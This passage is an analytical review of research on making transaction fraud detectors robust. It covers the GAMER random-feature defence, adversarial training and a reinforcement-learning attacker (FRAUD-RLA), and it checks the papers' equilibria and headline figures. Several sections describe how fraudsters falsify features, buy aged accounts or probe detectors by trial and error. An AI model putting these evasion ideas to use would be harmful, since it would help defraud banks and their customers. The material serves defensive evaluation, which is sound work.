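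Some of the defended networks were also tested against stronger versions of CAA. On phishing addresses, with the attack's budget raised to 5, ten times its usual size, the best TabNet with both adversarial training and generated records still caught more than 40% of the malicious addresses, while TabNet with adversarial training alone caught none.

Testing a model only with direct attacks can also overstate its robustness. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, a random forest still flagged 27.5% of risky loans when CAA attacked it directly, but only 6.5% when it was given records made to fool the VIME network. The forest has no gradient, so CAA could use only its evolutionary search and evidently missed many records that would have fooled it. Banks often use tree models for fraud detection, so a test of a defended tree model should include both direct attacks and records made to fool neural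 networks.

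## Fraudsters who falsify features without a small limit

The attacks in TabularBench had to stay within a fixed distance of the original record, but a fraudster can change a record as much as his money allows. If a new account looks suspicious, he can buy an old one, and if a large payment looks suspicious, he can send a tenth of the sum. Tan, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (2026) that adversarial training fails against such changes because it protects a detector only near the records it trained on. They propose an alternative, GAMER, which ignores some features at random so that falsifying them isn't worthwhile. The paper includes a test on real attacks from January 2023. Three of its nine authors work at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay.

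### Why the protection might be local

Tan and colleagues blame missed frauds on gaps in the training data, and they give a bound on how much of the space of possible payments the data can cover. Suppose each training record shows the detector the right answer within a small cube around it. If the cube has side ε, each of the d features has a range of L, and there are N records, then

coverage ≤ N·(ε/L)^d

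If each of 10,000 records covers a cube a tenth as wide as the range of each feature, the records could cover the whole space with four features, but at most a millionth of it with ten. Adversarial training adds examples close to the existing records, but a fraudster can falsify features enough to move far from all of them.

The bound applies to coverage, not accuracy. A detector can be right about a payment unlike any in its training data if it has learned a general pattern, such as that large first payments to new accounts are risky. Using fewer features improves coverage but discards information. If a detector used only the amount, its training data would cover almost all possible values, but it would still miss most frauds. The bank therefore needs a way to decide which features to drop.

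### Making falsification unprofitable

GAMER bases this decision on what each feature costs to falsify. According to market data that Tan and colleagues cite, an account about six months old sells for around $42 and a new one for around $21, so looking established costs a fraudster an extra $21. They treat each feature as a game between bank and fraudster, and the bank uses the feature with probability

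p = min(1, C/ΔU)

Falsifying a feature costs the fraudster C and gains him ΔU if the detector uses that feature. He pays C every time, but the detector uses the feature only a share p of the time, so he breaks even when p·ΔU = C. Suppose making an account look older costs him $21 and raises his expected takings by $30 when the detector considers account age. If the detector considers it for 70% of payments, he gains 0.7 × $30 = $21 on average and breaks even. If the gain were only $15, the bank could use the feature every time, because falsifying it would cost him more than he gained.

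GAMER has two models. The Completer is an ordinary detector that uses all the features. The Selector uses a random selection of them, drawn with the probabilities above, in training and in use. For boosted trees, the Selector averages many models, each trained on a different random selection. For each payment, a statistical test compares the two models' fraud scores. If they differ by more than a threshold set on the training data, GAMER treats the payment as falsified and follows the Selector. Otherwise it follows the Completer. GAMER also accepts every fraud verdict from the Completer, whatever the test result, because fraudsters falsify payments to avoid detection.

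GAMER therefore flags everything that the ordinary detector flags, and sometimes more, so it catches at least as many frauds but also raises at least as many false alarms. With the common 5% threshold, about one honest transaction in twenty would fail the test by chance. The company in the January 2023 test handles about 110,000 transactions a day, of which customers report 200 to 300 as fraud, so the Selector would determine whether up to about 5,500 honest ones are flagged each day. The paper doesn't report how many of these GAMER flags.

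### An example with one feature

Tan and colleagues compare their method with adversarial training in a small example. One feature follows a bell curve centred on −1 for legitimate payments and on 1 for frauds, both with a variance of 1.5. The best detector flags everything above 0. It misses 20.71% of the frauds and flags the same share of legitimate payments.

For $4, the fraudster can falsify the feature, which moves the frauds to a wider curve centred on 0.5, with a variance of 2.5. The detector then misses 37.59% of them. Retraining on the falsified frauds moves the cut-off only from 0 to −0.0324, and the detector still misses 36.82%, because the falsified values overlap heavily with legitimate ones. To bring the missed share back to 20.71%, the bank would have to flag about 43% of legitimate payments.

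The bank could also ignore the feature and rely on others, which miss 25% of frauds and flag 21% of legitimate payments. A fraud that gets through is worth $50, so the fraudster's average profit per attempt is:

| | He falsifies | He doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bank uses the feature | $14.80 | $10.36 |
| Bank ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |

If the bank always used the feature, he would always falsify it. The bank therefore chooses p so that both of his options pay the same:

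8.5(1 − p) + 14.795p = 12.5(1 − p) + 10.355p

This gives p = 4/8.44, or about 0.474, and a profit of about $11.48. Tan and colleagues print 0.4515 and $11.342, which can't be the equilibrium. At 0.4515, falsifying earns the fraudster $11.34 and not falsifying earns him $11.53, so he would stop falsifying. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the methods:

| Detector | Fraudster's profit |
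|---|---|
| Ordinary | $14.80 |
| Retrained on falsified frauds | $14.41 |
| Never uses the feature | $12.50 |
| Uses it with probability 0.474 | $11.48 |

Dropping the feature altogether accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the ordinary detector. In the equilibrium, the fraudster falsifies about a quarter of the time, and the bank misses 25.0% of frauds, the same as if it never used the feature. His profit is lower than in that case only because he spends about $1 per attempt on falsification. The bank would do better to use the feature with a probability slightly below the equilibrium. At 0.47, falsifying no longer pays, and if the fraudster realises this and stops, the bank misses only 23.0%.

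The example also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the retrained detector can use only the falsified feature. A detector that trained on falsified frauds with all its features could learn to rely on the others, which would cut the share of frauds it misses to about 25% and the fraudster's profit to $12.50. GAMER would still do better, but by about $1 instead of $3.

The payoffs don't include false alarms. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the fraudster loses counts as a gain for the bank, including the money he spends on falsification.

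Real features can also change together, whereas Tan and colleagues assume that a fraudster falsifies each one separately. A fraudster who found a way to make his account look familiar to the Milan detectors would simultaneously change all 12 features that those detectors share about the account. If the bank used each feature independently with a probability of 0.65, it would ignore all 12 only about three times in a million, so it would have to use or ignore such features as a group.

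### Simulated attacks on public data

In simulations, Tan and colleagues compared GAMER with four kinds of adversarial training. The first used FGSM, the second PGD, and the third CW, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, TRADES, penalises a model for scoring a record and its altered copy differently. All four trained against changes of up to 50/255 (about 0.2) in each rescaled feature.

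The simulated fraudster has a total budget, and each feature has a randomly chosen cost. The table gives F1 scores for a small neural network at the lowest and highest budgets. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Training | Anonymised card data, budget 100 | Anonymised card data, budget 500 | Online payments, budget 20 | Online payments, budget 100 |
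|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.873 | 0.283 | 0.741 | 0.419 |
| FGSM | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.510 | 0.464 |
| PGD | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.593 | 0.565 |
| CW | 0.911 | 0.734 | 0.595 | 0.542 |
| TRADES | 0.757 | 0.704 | 0.587 | 0.562 |
| GAMER | 0.940 | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.672 |

GAMER has the best score in every column, but the results barely support the claim that adversarial training fails because falsification is unlimited. The published algorithm cannot move any feature further than the budget divided by the sum of all the costs. The costs average about 16, so they add up to roughly 2,700 for the 173 features of the online payments. A budget of 100 therefore moves each feature by at most 0.04, a fifth of the change that the networks were adversarially trained to withstand.

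These networks did badly on the online payments for a different reason. The training had damaged their normal performance, so even without an attack they scored between 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.80 for GAMER. The attack made only a small further difference.

The anonymised card data are a better test of the objection. They have only 30 features, so a budget of 500 moves each one by up to about 1, five times the limit used in training. The FGSM-trained network's F1 fell only from 0.859 to 0.832 as the budget rose from 100 to 500, but the CW-trained network's fell much more. Protection can therefore extend well beyond the training limit, although it doesn't always, and a fraudster couldn't set these anonymised features directly.

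GAMER was given the fraudster's exact costs in these simulations, but this advantage mattered less than the theory suggests. When Tan and colleagues gave it costs that were wrong by up to 300%, its average F1 on the online payments fell by only 6.5%. They also compared it with using each feature with a probability of 50%, which requires no knowledge of costs. GAMER's F1 was at most 16% higher on the online payments and at most 1.7% higher on the anonymised data. These results are reassuring for a bank that has to guess the costs, but they also suggest that much of the benefit comes from ignoring features at random rather than from solving the game.

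Randomness can also make a detector look more robust than it is, because an attack that relies on one random selection of features may fail on the next. A determined attacker would average over many selections. Tan and colleagues don't describe testing against such an attack.

### The attacks of January 2023

The paper's most valuable evidence comes from real fraud. An unnamed company, which Tan and colleagues describe as a world leader in online payments, provided business-to-business transactions, each with 302 features. The models trained on data from 7 October to 26 November 2022, and the test ran from 28 November 2022 to 28 January 2023. After 1 January, attacks increased sharply and doubled the company's rate of losses for the month. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found weaknesses in the detector and falsified their transactions to exploit them.

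Security experts at the company sorted the features into three groups by how much they cost to falsify, and estimated the costs as $81, $72.25 and $42.25 for a fraud worth $100. Tan and colleagues set the gain from falsifying a feature at the square root of 100 times its cost, which gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. Dividing each cost by $100 would instead give 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42. The costs are supposedly averages of several experts' estimates, but they are exactly the figures needed for the square root formula to produce round probabilities, so someone may have chosen the probabilities first.

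With these settings, the Selector uses 196 to 272 of the 302 features on average. This reduction is modest, so the argument that fewer features give much better coverage hardly applies.

The results over the two months were:

| Method | TabNet, AUROC | TabNet, F1 | LightGBM, AUROC | LightGBM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.751 | 0.550 | 0.780 | 0.534 |
| CW | 0.756 | 0.583 | not run | not run |
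| TRADES | 0.594 | 0.537 | not run | not run |
| PGD | 0.650 | 0.544 | not run | not run |
| FGSM | 0.554 | 0.516 | not run | not run |
| GAMER | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.666 |

On TabNet, GAMER's F1 was 24% higher than the ordinary network's and 17% higher than that of the best adversarially trained one. TabNet is a difficult case for adversarial training. Training with FGSM left it ranking payments little better than chance, and adversarial training also made it almost useless on TabularBench's loans. GAMER could not be compared with adversarial training on LightGBM, the kind of model that Feedzai trained adversarially, because all four adversarial training methods need gradients.

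The F1 scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the share of fraud in the test data, which the paper doesn't report. Tan and colleagues kept only two legitimate transactions for each fraud in the training data. If the test data had the same ratio, a detector that flagged every transaction would score 0.50, close to the ordinary LightGBM's 0.534.

The paper's headline result is an average F1 gain of 67.5%. In the results, this gain is measured against the Completer, GAMER's own undefended model, so it doesn't show an advantage over adversarial training. The abstract gives the figure beside a claim that GAMER outperforms traditional robustness methods, and Tan, Zhao and colleagues' conference slides give it without naming a comparison.

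It is also much larger than the 24.7% gain over ordinary LightGBM in the table, although both use the same algorithm and period. Averaging daily percentage gains could explain the difference. If F1 stayed at 0.8 on one day and rose from 0.2 to 0.5 on another, the average daily gain would be 75%, but the average score would rise by only 30%.

The daily results fit the explanation that the January attackers exploited particular features. The Completer's F1 dropped after 1 January, while the Selector and GAMER held up better. But none of the models was retrained during the two months. A company that updated its detector every week or two would have added some of the January frauds to its training data, and the test doesn't show how much of GAMER's advantage would have remained.

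Tan and colleagues also report that GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% after deployment and that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. They say that attackers moved to other payment platforms and that the method also worked against online gambling and account takeovers. They give no data for these claims and no comparison period that would rule out other causes. If the attackers moved elsewhere, the company benefited but total fraud may not have fallen.

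### Large edits were missing from the comparison

All four adversarial baselines make limited changes to numerical features, and none swaps a beneficiary, a device or a card. The tests therefore compare GAMER with adversarial training borrowed from image classification, not with the versions designed for transactions.

Those versions don't depend on small changes. Paladini and colleagues replace the beneficiary and the connection completely, and Melo and colleagues let a fraudster switch to a different card. A Milan surrogate starts from a legitimate payment, so it ends up among the legitimate-looking records, where a careful fraudster would want his own payment to be. The objection that adversarial training covers only the area around known frauds therefore doesn't apply to it.

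Kireev and colleagues tested their cost-based training on the same public set of online payments that Tan and colleagues used. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* cites this work but doesn't compare GAMER with it, although both methods rely on the fraudster's costs. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, attackers had little success against the trained models unless they spent more than the defender had assumed. An attacker with $1,000 made a large profit when the defender had assumed a budget of $10.

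Part of the objection therefore still applies in a different form. Adversarial training on transactions protects against the edits and budgets that the defender anticipated. The limit can be very wide, but if a fraudster finds an edit outside it, the detector won't have been trained on that kind of edit.

Accuracy falls as the limit widens. Kireev and colleagues compared their trained models with one that ignored every feature the attacker could change, and so couldn't be fooled by changes to them. On the online payments, this model had an accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary one, on a test where guessing would give 50%. When they trained against a budget of $30, accuracy fell so far that ignoring the features was the better choice. Dropping the feature also worked better than retraining on it in the one-feature example.

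The overlap between falsified and honest values limits both the Milan method and GAMER. But GAMER can make a perfect disguise a waste of money if the fraudster also has to falsify features that the bank often ignores.

### An attacker who starts from nothing

A distance limit applies only when the attacker starts with a record and alters it. *FRAUD-RLA*, published in February 2025, describes an attacker who has no original record. He holds stolen cards and can choose some features of each payment, such as the amount. He knows others, such as the type of card, but can't change them. He can't see the features derived from the card's and payment terminal's histories. Unlike the Milan thief, he doesn't need a set of bank transfers or malware on the victim's device.

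The attacker uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A small neural network takes the known features as input and outputs a typical value and a spread for each feature he can choose. He draws values from that range, submits the payment, and gets a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Training then shifts the network's output towards values that worked. Since he may lose a card on any attempt, he has to balance trying new values against repeating ones that have succeeded. The detector also has a fixed rule that rejects very high or very low values.

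The attacker's success depended mainly on the type of detector. In simulated card payments where he could neither see nor control the features based on card and terminal histories, he got 80% of his first 300 frauds past a neural network, and 97% over 4,000 attempts. Against a random forest, he succeeded with 24% of the first 300 and 28% over 4,000. Both detectors had missed only about 18% of ordinary frauds. The forest was much easier to fool when he controlled more of the features, and on the anonymised card data he usually beat both kinds of detector.

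These experiments support Tan and colleagues' view that an attacker can reach a successful fraud without staying close to a known one. They don't test whether adversarial training would stop the attacker, because none of the detectors had a defence. The detectors were also never retrained, and the attacker learned the outcome of each attempt immediately. *FRAUD-RLA* acknowledges that delayed feedback, limits on how often a card can be used, and categorical fields would make a real attack harder, and it describes the method as a research tool, not an immediate threat.

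The same researchers were working on a defence that trains a detector to rely mainly on features the attacker can't control or see. This resembles GAMER's preference for features that are expensive to falsify, but without the random selection. The loss in accuracy would depend on how much information is carried by the features an attacker can control or see. When Kireev and colleagues removed every feature an attacker could change, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points for detecting automated Twitter accounts, but by 7 points for online payments and 12 for home loans.
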